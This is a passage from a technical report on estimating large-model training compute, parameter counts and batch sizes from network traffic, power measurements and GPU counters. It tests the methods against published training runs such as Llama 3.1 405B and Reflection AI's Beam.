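Jiang and colleagues tested the parts of LLMPrism separately. On a 2,880-chip section of the platform, LLMPrism found 19 training jobs. The researchers checked its labels on five jobs of 1,024 chips each. With one minute of flow records, which covers only ten steps if each lasts six seconds, 96% of the labels were correct before the transitivity check and 100% after it. The researchers also compared the reconstructed timeline with the real one for a single 1,024-chip job, and the error was within 0.3%, or 18 milliseconds in a six-second step.

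An error of 0.3% in the step period is negligible next to the uncertainty about utilization, which could easily be a factor of two. The layout labels matter more, because a wrong replica size makes the parameter count wrong by the same factor. The labels were all correct on the five jobs tested, but that is a small sample from one platform, and the customers were internal teams that cooperated with the platform. Jiang and colleagues also didn't try to infer the parameter count or the training compute, so their tests don't show how well the full inference from traffic to compute works.

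Fully sharded jobs may be harder to divide into steps, because their parameter gathers leave shorter pauses in the traffic and may repeat for every micro-batch. An observer who mistook each repetition for a step would get a period several times too short, and would underestimate the compute and traffic volume per step by the same factor. If the job scatters gradients only once per step, the observer can look for the longer cycle that contains the scatter.

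### Layout from throughput alone

SkeletonHunter, which Liu and colleagues developed at Alibaba Cloud, infers the layout from less information. The provider can't see how its customers have built their models, and for privacy and stability reasons it doesn't modify the networking software inside their containers to log individual connections. But it knows which network cards belong to each job and how much data each card transfers per second. SkeletonHunter uses this data to work out which cards need to communicate, then tests only those connections for faults.

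Chips that hold the same slice of the model in different replicas do the same work at the same point in each step, so their traffic rises and falls together. Traffic from chips in different pipeline stages follows different patterns over time. SkeletonHunter uses a short-time Fourier transform to find the frequencies in each card's throughput and how they change over time, then clusters cards with similar frequencies.

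Clustering by similarity alone might produce irregular sizes, so the system adds constraints based on how training jobs are organized. The clusters should be as equal in size as possible, and their typical size must divide the total number of cards. No cluster may contain two cards from the same server, because Liu and colleagues assume that all the chips in a server work on the same replica. The cluster size is then the number of replicas, and dividing the total number of cards by it gives the number of chips per replica. The system orders the pipeline stages by the timing of their bursts, which come slightly earlier in one stage than in the next.

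Liu and colleagues give the example of a 512-chip job with eight replicas, each with eight pipeline stages of eight chips. If the provider knew only that cards exchange traffic with cards in the same position in other servers, it would have to test 64 destinations for each card. Knowing the layout reduces that to nine. Nine fits a chip in the middle of the pipeline, which has seven counterparts in the other replicas and two neighbouring stages.

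In six months of production use, 98.2% of the system's alarms were real network failures, and it caught 99.3% of all known failures and located the faulty component with 95.7% accuracy. Liu and colleagues report no accuracy for the inferred layouts, but these results offer some indirect support for them. For jobs with 2,048 cards, the system tested about 2,600 connections per round instead of about 60,400. If the layouts had often left out connections that carried training traffic, the system should have missed failures there. But Liu and colleagues learned of missed failures only when customers reported them, and a layout with a few unnecessary connections would have gone unnoticed.

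The assumption about servers also limits the method. If a model is small enough for each chip to hold a whole replica, the eight chips in a server belong to different replicas, and the system would count too few of them. Liu and colleagues add that the inferred layout may be inaccurate when customers are debugging software or split a model in a way the system doesn't know.

Even so, SkeletonHunter shows that a provider can run this kind of inference routinely on a large cloud. It monitored more than 40,000 network cards and about 2,000 jobs at a time. LLMPrism's published results are better evidence that the inferred layout is right, but the method needs a record of every transfer.

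### How often the counters are read

Many monitoring systems record running byte totals rather than individual transfers. A network card or switch port counts the bytes it has sent, and software reads the counter at fixed intervals. The difference between two readings, divided by the interval, is the average rate. This method counts every byte, however long the interval is, but it can't show how the rate varied between readings.

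SkeletonHunter reads its counters once per second. In one typical container, the recorded peaks reached about 15 gigabits per second, although Liu and colleagues note that the actual peaks were close to the full speed of the card. A 200-gigabit card would produce such a reading if it sent at full speed for 75 milliseconds and stayed silent for the rest of the second. One-second readings hide the height and shape of the burst but give its timing to within a second. That is precise enough on Alibaba's platform, where a step typically takes about 30 seconds.

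Readings taken every 15 seconds can hide the bursts completely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, trained small language models on four chips in two servers while testing a cap on network bandwidth. Their graphs show a flat line at around 2 gigabytes per second. The real traffic was a series of short spikes near the link's full speed of 12.5 gigabytes per second, so the link must have been idle most of the time.

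Infrequent readings can also produce a false period. Suppose a job sends a short burst every six seconds, starting at second zero, and the observer reads the counter every 15 seconds. The first interval contains the bursts at 0, 6 and 12 seconds, and the next contains those at 18 and 24. The readings alternate between three bursts and two, which looks like a 30-second cycle. To avoid this, the observer has to read the counter at least twice per step, here at least every three seconds, and preferably more often.

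Once the bursts are distinct, the period is easy to measure precisely. With one-second readings, an observer who follows 100 steps over ten minutes might misplace the first and last bursts by a second each, which changes the average period by only 0.3%. Finding the order of the pipeline stages requires finer data. In a six-second step with 16 stages, neighbouring stages would probably start their bursts a fraction of a second apart, so one-second readings might not separate them.

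Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that software is the main obstacle to faster monitoring. The hardware counters register a transfer almost instantly, but the standard tools they used export the values only every few seconds. Millisecond readings would require a custom system and closely synchronized clocks on all the servers. An observer who only wants the step period doesn't need millisecond readings.

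The parameter count can't be recovered from average traffic without the step period. In the 400-billion-parameter example, the chips send 101 terabytes of gradients every six seconds, or about 16.8 terabytes per second. A model twice as large with twelve-second steps would produce the same average rate.

An observer can still estimate the batch size, B, without knowing the step period. With 64 replicas and 16-bit gradients, each parameter adds 2 × 63 × 2 = 252 bytes to the job's traffic per step and requires 6B FLOP. The ratio of compute to traffic is therefore 6B/252 FLOP per byte, regardless of the step period or the model size. At 40% utilization, the 8,192 chips perform about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 195,000 FLOP per byte of traffic, which gives a batch of about 8.2 million tokens. This only works if the observer knows the number of replicas and the type of synchronization, and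 if pipeline traffic is small enough to ignore.

A traffic counter's location matters, as does how often it is read. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used for language-model development, had byte counters for only one of the cluster's two groups of servers. One large job ran across both groups, so the counters covered only part of it. Another shared its group with a six-server job, and the counters couldn't separate their traffic. Total traffic between that group's servers and switches ranged from 254.5 to 626.9 gigabytes per second over a few seconds. Flow records avoid mixing jobs' traffic because they list the source and destination of each transfer.

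An inspector's own equipment can have similar gaps. nacicankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the links between racks captures all the traffic that leaves a rack but none that stays inside. If some of a chip's counterparts are in the same rack, the inspector would miss those pairs and might undercount the job's replicas.

### The optimizer update in power measurements

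The end of a step may also be detectable from a chip's power draw, without any network data. After the backward pass, the chip runs the optimizer update, which adjusts the parameters. The update does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves, so it is limited by memory bandwidth and the chip draws less power.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times per second. They collected 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The most distinctive sign of training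 was a short, deep dip in power during the optimizer update.

This could help with two weaknesses of network data. A neuroscience program may send periodic bursts as training does, but it has no optimizer update, so the update could help tell them apart. The update also happens once per step, regardless of the number of micro-batches, so it could show which of several nested rhythms is the step period. The sampling rate can be somewhat lower, since accuracy fell only slightly when Gargiulo and Kulp kept one reading in 256, or about 39,000 per second.

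So far, though, the method has worked only on one chip running alone. In a large job, chips also draw much less power while they wait for the gradient exchange just before the update, and that dip might be hard to tell apart from the update's own. A meter for a whole building would add up the power draw of thousands of chips whose updates don't coincide to the millisecond, which could blur the dip further. The probe also has to be on the chip's own power cable, so an outside observer would need physical access to the servers.

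## Training compute from allocation, running time and utilization

The hardware-based estimate of training compute is the number of chips, G, multiplied by the peak rate of each chip, F, the utilization, U, and the running time. For the customer with 8,192 H100s, sixty days at 40% utilization came to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Measuring the step period and synchronization volume takes a lot of work and would not make this figure more accurate.

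### Why the step period and the volume cancel out

Suppose the observer builds up the total from single steps instead. The running time divided by the step period, T, gives the number of steps, and each step costs 6 × N × B FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and B the number of tokens in the batch:

training compute = 6 × N × B × running time / T

The observer can get N from the synchronization volume and T from flow records. But the size of the gradient exchange hardly depends on B, so the observer has to calculate B from the compute per step:

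B = (G × F × U × T) / (6 × N)

Putting this B into the previous formula cancels both 6 × N and T, which leaves G × F × U × running time.

Errors in measuring replica size or step time also cancel out of the total compute estimate. If the observer thinks a replica covers 256 chips when it covers 128, the estimate of N doubles and the estimate of B halves. If a step takes six seconds but the observer mistakes a two-second repetition within it for the whole step, the estimated number of steps triples and the estimated compute per step falls to a third.

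The observer can tell from the timing that the job ran 864,000 steps in sixty days, and from the volume that the model has 400 billion parameters. To get a better total from these figures, the observer also needs the number of tokens per step, which must come from another source, such as a declaration by the developer. If the developer declares a batch of 8 million tokens, the total is 6 × 400 billion × 8 million × 864,000, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This calculation doesn't require the peak rate or the utilization.

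The observer can then infer the utilization, which is 39% and quite plausible. A declared batch of 16 million tokens would imply 78%, which is hard to believe for 16-bit training. Either the chips would be using faster 8-bit arithmetic or one of the figures would be wrong.

### Chips and running time

Without a declared batch, the total is only as accurate as the four factors in the hardware-based estimate. The number of chips is usually the most reliable, but customers may hold chips that do no training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on racks of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips. The job used 64 chips in each rack, and the other eight were spares that ran less important work until something failed. Pretraining, the main phase of training on text, used 6,144 chips, 64 in each of 96 racks. A provider that counted every chip in those racks would get 6,912, or 12.5%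 too many. Flow records would correct the count, because the spares take no part in the gradient exchange.

Running time is less certain because failures interrupt large jobs. When a chip fails, the job usually stops, reloads the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps taken since that save. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes on 100,000 chips. They consider the effect on compute estimates minimal, citing an analysis of Llama 3's training in which failures every three hours lowered utilization by about 1%.

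The figures for Beam suggest that the loss can be much larger. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection AI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days. The 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Utilization was 21% when the job ran steadily and 18% including the slow steps after restarts. At 18%, the hardware-based estimate is 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40% higher. The two estimates would match if utilization averaged 13% over the 21.9 days. Downtime and repeated steps could explain much of the gap, since an average over steps leaves out the time when no steps are running.

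An observer with network logs can subtract downtime, because the bursts stop when the job stops. Repeated steps are harder to find, because they produce the same traffic as new ones. If a job saves its progress every hour and fails every six hours, it repeats half an hour of work per failure on average, or about 8% of its running time. The chips did this work, but it contributed nothing to the finished model, and the 6ND rule leaves it out.

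### Peak rate and numerical precision

On newer chips, the peak rate doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and doubles again at 4 bits. An Nvidia study, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), gives the GB200's 16-bit peak as 2,500 trillion FLOP per second. An observer who assumes 40% utilization but doesn't know the precision therefore gets three possible totals for a GB200 job, and the largest is four times the smallest.

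Real training speeds up much less than this. When Pedersen and colleagues timed large matrix multiplications on a GB200, 8-bit arithmetic was about 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit, and 4-bit about 3.4 times. The gain is smaller over a whole training step, because much of the other work runs no faster. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a GB200 processed 18,812 tokens per second in 16-bit training, 27,622 with Nvidia's own 4-bit software (1.5 times as fast), and 37,877 with the fastest custom version (2 times). These gains are half or less of the gain in peak rate.

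Utilization figures can also mislead an observer who doesn't know which peak they refer to. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* gives 64% for Nvidia's 4-bit software, but measures it against the 16-bit peak. Against the 4-bit peak, utilization would be 16%. An observer who multiplied the 64% by the 4-bit peak would overestimate the compute fourfold. Even the usual guess of 40%, applied to the 4-bit peak, would be 1.8 to 2.5 times too high for the two 4-bit runs.

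Pedersen and colleagues followed a pretraining job on 6,144 GB200s that normally mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic but used only 16-bit during some debugging periods. Each chip's throughput was roughly the same in both modes. Reported utilization rose in the 16-bit periods only because it was measured against a lower peak. An observer is therefore probably safer estimating the FLOP per second that a chip actually delivers than guessing the peak rate and the utilization separately.

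The size of a message can show whether gradients travel at 16 or 32 bits, but it doesn't establish the precision of the calculations, because a job can calculate at one precision and communicate at another. When work at several precisions shares the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use the peak rate for the smallest number format. They accept that this may overestimate the total. An outside observer who uses this method gets an upper limit rather than a best guess.

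### Utilization in recent training jobs

The usual range for utilization, 20% to 60%, spans a factor of three. If the true value lies within that range, an observer who assumes 35%, near the geometric mean, would be wrong by a factor of at most 1.7 in either direction. Recent reports show that utilization often falls outside the range.

Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, while the company considers 35% to 50% healthy. A separate set of 608 jobs on H100s averaged 25%, but the nine largest, with 5,888 chips each, reached only 14%. The lower end of the usual range is therefore too high. With a range of 12% to 60%, the best single guess is about 27%, which could be wrong by a factor of 2.2.

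Other developers get much higher throughput from similar hardware. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300s, or 1.06 × 10¹⁵ per chip. This is more than twice what Beam's chips delivered during steady running. Both developers were training mixture-of-experts models on the same type of chip, and both published their figures in November 2026.

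| Job | Chips | Trillion FLOP per second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, Beam, steady running | 6,144 GB300 | 470 | 21% |
| Fan and colleagues, 2 trillion parameters | 12,288 GB300 | 1,060 | 47% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, average of 608 jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 250 | 25% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 1,024-chip jobs | 1,024 H100 | 350 | 35% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, largest jobs | 5,888 H100 | 135 | 14% |
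| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, 16-bit | 32 GB200 | 1,090 | 44% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, fastest 4-bit | 32 GB200 | 2,190 | 88% |

The percentages for the GB300 jobs use the 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second that Reflection AI gives for its version of the chip.

Job size predicts utilization poorly. On the H100 clusters, jobs with 1,024 chips averaged 35% and those with 1,536 chips only 12%. But Fan and colleagues kept 98% of the throughput per chip when they scaled from 4,096 chips to 12,288.

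Software matters more. Fan and colleagues' method ran up to 1.55 times as fast as an existing one on the same models and chips. Reflection AI shortened its steps by 10% by replacing a single routine. In a robotics job on 256 H100s, a debugging option left on by mistake made the chips wait for slow checks at every exchange, and utilization rose by a factor of 2.5 when the team removed it. A provider that knew only the number and type of chips could not have predicted any of these differences.

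Very high utilization is unlikely because peak rates assume that the chip runs at its maximum clock speed, and chips slow down to limit power and heat. During a long series of large 16-bit multiplications, an H100 averaged 1,352 megahertz, compared with a maximum of 1,830 for the units that do this work. At that average speed, the chip could have delivered only 74% of its peak rate, even if those units had been busy in every cycle.

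For Beam, a guess of 40% would have given 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining. That is three times the parameter-based figure and just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

### Recomputed operations

Hardware FLOP utilization, unlike model FLOP utilization, includes the work that chips repeat to save memory. The difference depends on how much of the forward pass the chips recompute. If they recompute all of it, they perform 8N FLOP per token instead of 6N, so hardware utilization is a third higher than model utilization.

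Pedersen and colleagues found almost exactly this difference in an 8-billion-parameter model that generates video. The training software reported 26% utilization, but measurements on the chips gave 34%. The software had not counted a full recomputation of the forward pass, and counting it raised the reported figure to 33%.

Many jobs recompute less than this. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes recomputing only selected operations. Together with other savings, this cut the memory needed to train DeepSeek-V3 from 199.5 gigabytes per chip to under 80. Beam's pretraining needed no recomputation, although a later phase with much longer texts recomputed everything.

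An observer who multiplies chips, peak rate and time by hardware utilization counts all the operations the chips performed, including any recomputation. This can be up to a third more than the model required. Step timing might help to distinguish the two counts. Without recomputation, the backward pass should take about twice as long as the forward pass, and with full recomputation about three times as long. But the observer would have to see where the forward pass ends, which is realistic only for some sharded jobs.

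### Twenty-three models estimated both ways

Erben and colleagues published the best comparison of the hardware-based and parameter-based methods, using 23 models from the research group Epoch AI's database. The two estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4 ± 0.68, where 0.68 is presumably the standard deviation. The R², which measures how closely one set of estimates follows the other, was 0.897, where 1 is a perfect fit.

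A high R² is easy to achieve when the models differ widely in size. If the regression used logarithms, as is common for such data, and the models' compute had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, estimates typically off by a factor of two would still give an R² of about 0.9. The average factor of 1.4 and its spread are much more useful to a regulator deciding about a single model.

The comparison also relies on information that an outsider doesn't have, because it includes only models whose developers disclosed the necessary details. Developers normally calculate utilization by dividing the 6 × N × B FLOP of a step by what the chips could have done at peak in the same time. Multiplying a disclosed U by the number of chips, the peak rate and the running time mostly reverses this division and returns 6 × N × D, where D is the number of training tokens, so the two estimates are bound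 to agree to some extent. The remaining differences probably come from details such as downtime, spare chips or a utilization figure from an unusually good stretch of the run. Beam fits this explanation, because its two estimates also differ by a factor of 1.4 even though both use the developer's figures.

The agreement shows that the two methods measure roughly the same quantity and that a regulator can use one to check a developer's figures for the other. An outsider's estimate of total compute could still be off by more than a factor of 1.4, because the outsider has to guess the utilization, and an error in that guess can compound any existing discrepancy. If the guess is too high by a factor of 1.7 and the records overstate productive time by a factor of 1.4, the estimate will be too high by a factor of 2.4.

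Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when some of the inputs were guesses. They suggest that regulators ask developers for both estimates and take the geometric mean. For a typical pair, the mean is about 18% from each estimate. A cloud provider can't reduce its error this way, because it has only the hardware-based estimate.

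### Measuring utilization with chip counters

Instead of guessing the utilization, an observer with access to the machines could read it from counters inside the chips. Nvidia's chips do nearly all their training arithmetic in tensor cores, units built for matrix multiplication. One counter records the share of clock cycles in which these units are active, and another gives the current clock speed. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the two:

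utilization ≈ tensor-core activity × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

If the tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the chip runs at 80% of its maximum clock speed, utilization is 40%. The method needs no information about the model and no changes to the training code. It also works with infrequent readings. With one reading every 30 seconds over 50 minutes, sampling the clock speed added less than 0.25 percentage points of error.

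The researchers first tested the formula on 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, for which they knew the exact number of operations. Its estimates were typically 1 to 3 percentage points too high, mainly because the chip pads matrices to fit fixed block sizes and then multiplies the padding too. After a correction for padding, at least 95% of the estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true value at every precision tested.

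Results were more mixed on real jobs. Across the 608 H100 jobs, the counters and the training software both gave an average utilization of about 25%, but their estimates for the same job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and the correlation was only 0.53. Much of the disagreement arose because the software had miscounted the operations the model required in 82 jobs. Leaving those jobs out raised the correlation to 0.78. For jobs with at least 768 chips, which matter most for compute thresholds, the average difference was below 5 points in every size group.

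The clearest miscount was in a mixture-of-experts model trained on 288 chips. The software reported 54% utilization, which would have made it one of the most efficient jobs on the clusters, but the counters gave 26%. The software had assumed that the experts worked at the model's full width, when they worked on a compressed version of each token. Correcting this lowered the software's figure to 18%. The error was unintentional, but an inspector who relied on the developer's original figure would have overestimated the compute by a factor of three.

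The method did best on the pretraining job with 6,144 GB200s, which Pedersen and colleagues followed for 711 hours. The moment-by-moment correlation between the counter and software figures was 0.72. The job ran in 174 separate stretches, and when the researchers averaged over each stretch, the correlation rose to 0.98. On average, the counter and software figures were within 1 percentage point of each other.

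For the customer with 8,192 H100s, a counter reading of 40% with an error of 4 points would narrow the estimated total from 0.8–2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.5–1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Recomputation would then add more uncertainty than the counter's error. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, only 30 of the 40 points are operations the model requires, and the total falls to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The counter records how often the tensor cores are active but not which number format they use, so a reading of 25% on an H100 could mean about 250 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits or twice that at 8 bits. The inspector would have to learn the format from the developer or from a more detailed tool.

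An inspector could also combine counter readings with the step period to estimate training compute. Measuring utilization for an hour would give the compute of a single step, G × F × U × T. Multiplying this by the number of bursts in the network logs gives the total for the whole run, without assuming that utilization stayed the same or that the job never stopped. This method does assume that every step uses the same amount of compute, so the inspector would need a new measurement whenever the batch size changed.

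*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses counters to check claims about a model's size while the model is answering queries. The number of operations in each matrix multiplication, and the amount of data the chip loads for it, depend on the model's width and number of layers. The paper's program searches for a model that would match the counter readings but violate the claim. For a claim that a model has at least 10 billion parameters, for example, it looks for a smaller model that fits the readings.

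The tests in the *Wave* code repository cover versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on three types of Nvidia chip, including the H100. They check whether the program accepts a claimed minimum of 0.75 times the true size and rejects one of 1.25 times. A similar test of maximum sizes uses a single small configuration with a width of 1,024, far below that of today's large models.

*Wave* needs Nsight Compute, a detailed profiling tool from Nvidia. Pedersen and colleagues describe such tools as accurate but too slow for continuous monitoring, and better suited to short, targeted checks. *Wave* also would not improve a hardware-based estimate of training compute, because it estimates model size, which cancels out of that calculation.

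Both methods require running software on the training machines, so network monitoring alone isn't enough. A customer who rents bare-metal servers controls all the software on them, so the provider would need the customer's cooperation to read the counters and could trust the readings only as far as it trusts the customer.

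## Batch size, tested on Llama 3.1 405B

An observer can estimate the batch size, B, from the step period and a guess about utilization. Another method uses the traffic between chips in a pipeline, which grows with the amount of text, unlike the gradient exchange. Meta published enough detail about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods.

### Estimating the batch from timing

The timing method divides the compute of one step by the 6 × N FLOP that each token requires:

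B = (G × F × U × T) / (6 × N)

The estimated batch size, B, is proportional to the utilization, U, so a guess for U that is 20% too high makes B 20% too large. B is inversely proportional to the parameter count, N, so overestimating N by 50% makes B a third too small. The two errors multiply, and B is furthest off when U is too low and N too high, or the reverse.

The step time isn't enough to estimate the batch size without the number of chips. Nvidia publishes a benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B on 576, 1,152 and 2,304 H100s. The batch grows fourfold, from 252 to 1,008 sequences of 8,192 tokens, but the step time only rises from 17.5 to 17.7 seconds, because each chip has the same amount of work.

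For texts of this length, Nvidia counts about 9% more FLOP per token than 6 × N, mostly because it includes attention. An observer who measured utilization perfectly with chip counters and then divided by 6 × N would overestimate the batch by about 9%.

### Estimating the batch from pipeline messages

A pipeline message carries one list of numbers per token, as long as the model is wide, so

message size = b × h × q

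where b is the number of tokens in a micro-batch, h the width, and q the bytes per value, usually 2. In the backward pass, the next stage returns a message of the same size. A chip in the first stage sends one message and receives one for every micro-batch, and a chip in a middle stage sends two and receives two. Counting messages gives m, the number of micro-batches per step. With d replicas,

B = d × m × b = d × m × message size / (h × q)

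The 3-billion-parameter run that Li and colleagues measured in 2024 fits this formula exactly. A chip in the first stage handled 16 pipeline messages of 131 million bytes each, so there were eight micro-batches. At 2 bytes per value, each message held 65.5 million values. Dividing by the model's width of 2,000 gives 32,768 tokens per micro-batch. Multiplying by eight micro-batches and four replicas gives 1.05 million tokens, the batch size the researchers set.

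An outside observer would know only the 65.5 million, which is tokens multiplied by width, and would have to guess the width. The parameter count helps, because a typical language model has about 12 × layers × h² parameters. The observer also needs a typical ratio of width to layers. In Meta's two smaller Llama 3 models, the width is 102 and 128 times the number of layers. Replacing the number of layers with h divided by this ratio gives

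h ≈ cube root of (N × ratio / 12)

For 405 billion parameters, these two ratios give widths of 15,100 and 16,300, and the true width is 16,384. The guess is less accurate for Li and colleagues' model, which was unusually deep and narrow. An observer who inferred 3.1 billion parameters from its gradient traffic would expect a width of 3,000 to 3,200 instead of the actual 2,000, and would underestimate the batch size by more than a third.

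An observer who knows the message size to the byte can narrow down the width. The number of values in a message equals the number of tokens times the width, and here it is 65,536,000, or 2¹⁹ × 125. Text lengths and micro-batch sizes are usually powers of two, so the factor of 125 probably belongs to the width, which leaves 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 as the main candidates. However, an observer who expected a width of about 3,100 would probably choose 4,000 and get half the true batch size.

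An inspector with taps inside the servers could settle the question by counting layers. The same chip handled 680 tensor-parallel messages per step, or 85 per micro-batch. Li and colleagues count six such messages per layer when the chips recompute the forward pass, so 85 messages fit 14 layers with one left over. Four stages of about 14 layers make 56, and a 3.1-billion-parameter model with 56 layers should be about 2,100 wide, which points clearly to 2,000.

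Two common practices complicate the count. In an interleaved pipeline, each chip holds several separate groups of layers, and every micro-batch travels through the whole row of chips several times. Each pass produces its own messages, so the observer has to divide the count by the number of passes. The chips that share a layer may also each send either the full list of numbers, as in Li and colleagues' run, or only part of it. With eight chips per layer, confusing these two cases changes the estimate by a factor of eight. A job without a pipeline has no such messages.

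When the method works, the estimate of total training compute doesn't depend on utilization, because the observer can multiply 6 × N × B by the number of steps. But errors in N, which cancel out when B comes from timing, now affect the total. If the observer overestimates N by 50% and guesses the width from it, the width comes out 14% too high, the batch 13% too low and the total compute 31% too high. If the observer instead gets the exact width from the message size, the batch is right and the total is 50% too high.

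### What an observer would have measured at Meta

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's training setup. Meta processed most of the run's tokens in steps of about 16.8 million. In the 16,384-chip configuration, each replica of the model had 16 pipeline stages, with eight H100s sharing each layer. A replica therefore used 128 chips, and there were 128 replicas. Each replica processed 16 texts of 8,192 tokens per step. Each chip delivered 400 trillion FLOP per second, about 40% of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion.

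A training step takes 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million, or 4.1 × 10¹⁹, FLOP. The 16,384 chips, each running at 400 trillion FLOP per second, finish it in 6.2 seconds, or 6.8 seconds if Meta counted attention the way Nvidia does. This step period comes from Meta's published throughput, so the timing formula will return the true batch size when given the true utilization and parameter count. The calculation can show how sensitive the estimate is to wrong assumptions, but it can't independently check the method.

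With this layout, each chip held about 3.16 billion parameters. Meta sharded the gradients and the optimizer state, summed the gradients at 32 bits, and kept the gathered parameters for the backward pass. If Meta sent the parameters at 16 bits, each one added 2 bytes for the gather and 4 for the scatter, so each chip sent 18.8 gigabytes of synchronization traffic per step.

An observer who assumed a 16-bit all-reduce would count 4 bytes of traffic per parameter instead of 6 and get 608 billion parameters. Checking memory would only partly expose the error. Each chip's share would be 4.75 billion parameters. With AdamW, the update rule Meta used, a parameter typically takes 16 bytes of memory, including its gradient and optimizer state, so the share would fill 76 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte chip. That leaves almost no room for intermediate results, so a plain all-reduce is unlikely. But a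 job that shards its optimizer state and sends everything at 16 bits also has 4 bytes of traffic per parameter, and it would fit easily. To rule that out, the observer would have to notice that the gradient transfers were twice as large as the parameter transfers.

Someone who wrongly assumed fully sharded training with three 16-bit transfers would still get the correct 405 billion parameters, because those transfers also add up to 6 bytes per parameter.

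### The batch estimates for Llama

The table shows the batch size that an observer would calculate from a period of 6.2 seconds. The 304-billion estimate comes from assuming a 32-bit all-reduce, which sends 8 bytes per parameter.

| Parameter count | Utilization | Estimated batch (tokens) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion (correct) | 35% | 14.5 million | 13% too low |
| 608 billion | 40.4% (correct) | 11.2 million | 33% too low |
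| 608 billion | 35% | 9.7 million | 42% too low |
| 608 billion | 20% | 5.5 million | 67% too low |
| 304 billion | 60% | 33.2 million | 98% too high |

A guess of 35% for utilization is quite good, and 608 billion parameters is an easy mistake to make, but together they make the batch size estimate more than two fifths too low. The estimates in the table span a factor of six: a factor of three from utilization multiplied by a factor of two from the number of bytes per parameter.

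The pipeline messages would have given a better estimate. If each micro-batch was one text and every chip sent the full list of numbers, each message held 8,192 × 16,384 values and took up 268 megabytes. An observer who believed the model had 608 billion parameters would expect a width of 17,300 to 18,600 and so estimate a batch of 14.7 to 15.9 million tokens, which is 5% to 12% too low.

The exact message size removes even that error. The number of values is 2²⁷, so the width has to be a power of two. A width of 8,192 would mean at least 500 layers and one of 32,768 fewer than 50, so 16,384 is the only reasonable choice. Meta's communication library spread the traffic between two chips over 16 network flows to balance the load, so an observer with flow records would have to add the flows together and subtract the packet headers to get the exact size.

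Meta also used an interleaved pipeline. The paper's description suggests that each stage held a single layer, with separate stages for the token table and the output. That makes 128 stages on 16 positions, so each micro-batch passes through the pipeline eight times. In each step, a chip in the middle of the pipeline would then send 128 messages forward, eight for each of its 16 micro-batches.

An observer could see that the pipeline was interleaved, because the last server in the row would send results back to the first. But the number of passes would be unclear, and here a rough idea of utilization helps:

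| Assumed passes | Micro-batches | Batch (tokens) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 134 million | 324% |
| 4 | 32 | 34 million | 81% |
| 8 (correct) | 16 | 17 million | 40% |
| 16 | 8 | 8 million | 20% |

The first two cases are impossible or very unlikely, so eight passes would be the best guess. But these utilization figures assume the correct parameter count. If the observer assumed 608 billion parameters instead, eight passes would imply 61% utilization and 16 passes would imply 30%. The observer might then choose 16 and estimate half the true batch size. So when a pipeline is interleaved, the batch size estimate depends partly on utilization.

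### Changes during the run

Meta doubled the batch size twice during training, from 4 million tokens per step to 8 million after the first 252 million tokens, and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. An observer who didn't know either batch size would still notice the second change easily, because with the same chips and roughly the same utilization, the step period doubles when the batch doubles. At these batch sizes, 15.6 trillion tokens take about 1.1 million steps. Multiplying that step count by the final batch size would overestimate the number of tokens by 18%.

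A change in the number of chips is harder to interpret. Meta also lists a configuration with the same batch on 8,192 chips, where each chip delivered 430 trillion FLOP per second, which gives a period of 11.6 seconds. An observer who assumed constant utilization would conclude that the batch was 7% larger on 16,384 chips than on 8,192, when only the efficiency had changed.

The timing estimate is further off for the last phase of pretraining, in which Meta trained on texts of up to 131,072 tokens. Attention takes much more compute per token in long texts. By Nvidia's formula, a token in a text of that length takes 2.3 times as much compute as the 6 × N rule gives. If the chips keep up the same rate, each step takes 2.3 times as long and the observer overestimates the batch by the same factor. The formula may overstate the compute somewhat, since it counts comparisons with later tokens that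 training software can skip. This phase used about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total, so it has a limited effect on an estimate for the whole run.

Pipeline messages should still give the right batch size in this phase. Meta divided each long text among 16 groups of chips, so each chip handled 8,192 tokens. The 128 chips that hold the same parameters are spread across eight replicas, with 16 in each. Multiplying 128 chips by 16 micro-batches and 8,192 tokens gives 16.8 million tokens again, so the observer doesn't need to know that the texts are longer.

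### Total compute from chip-hours

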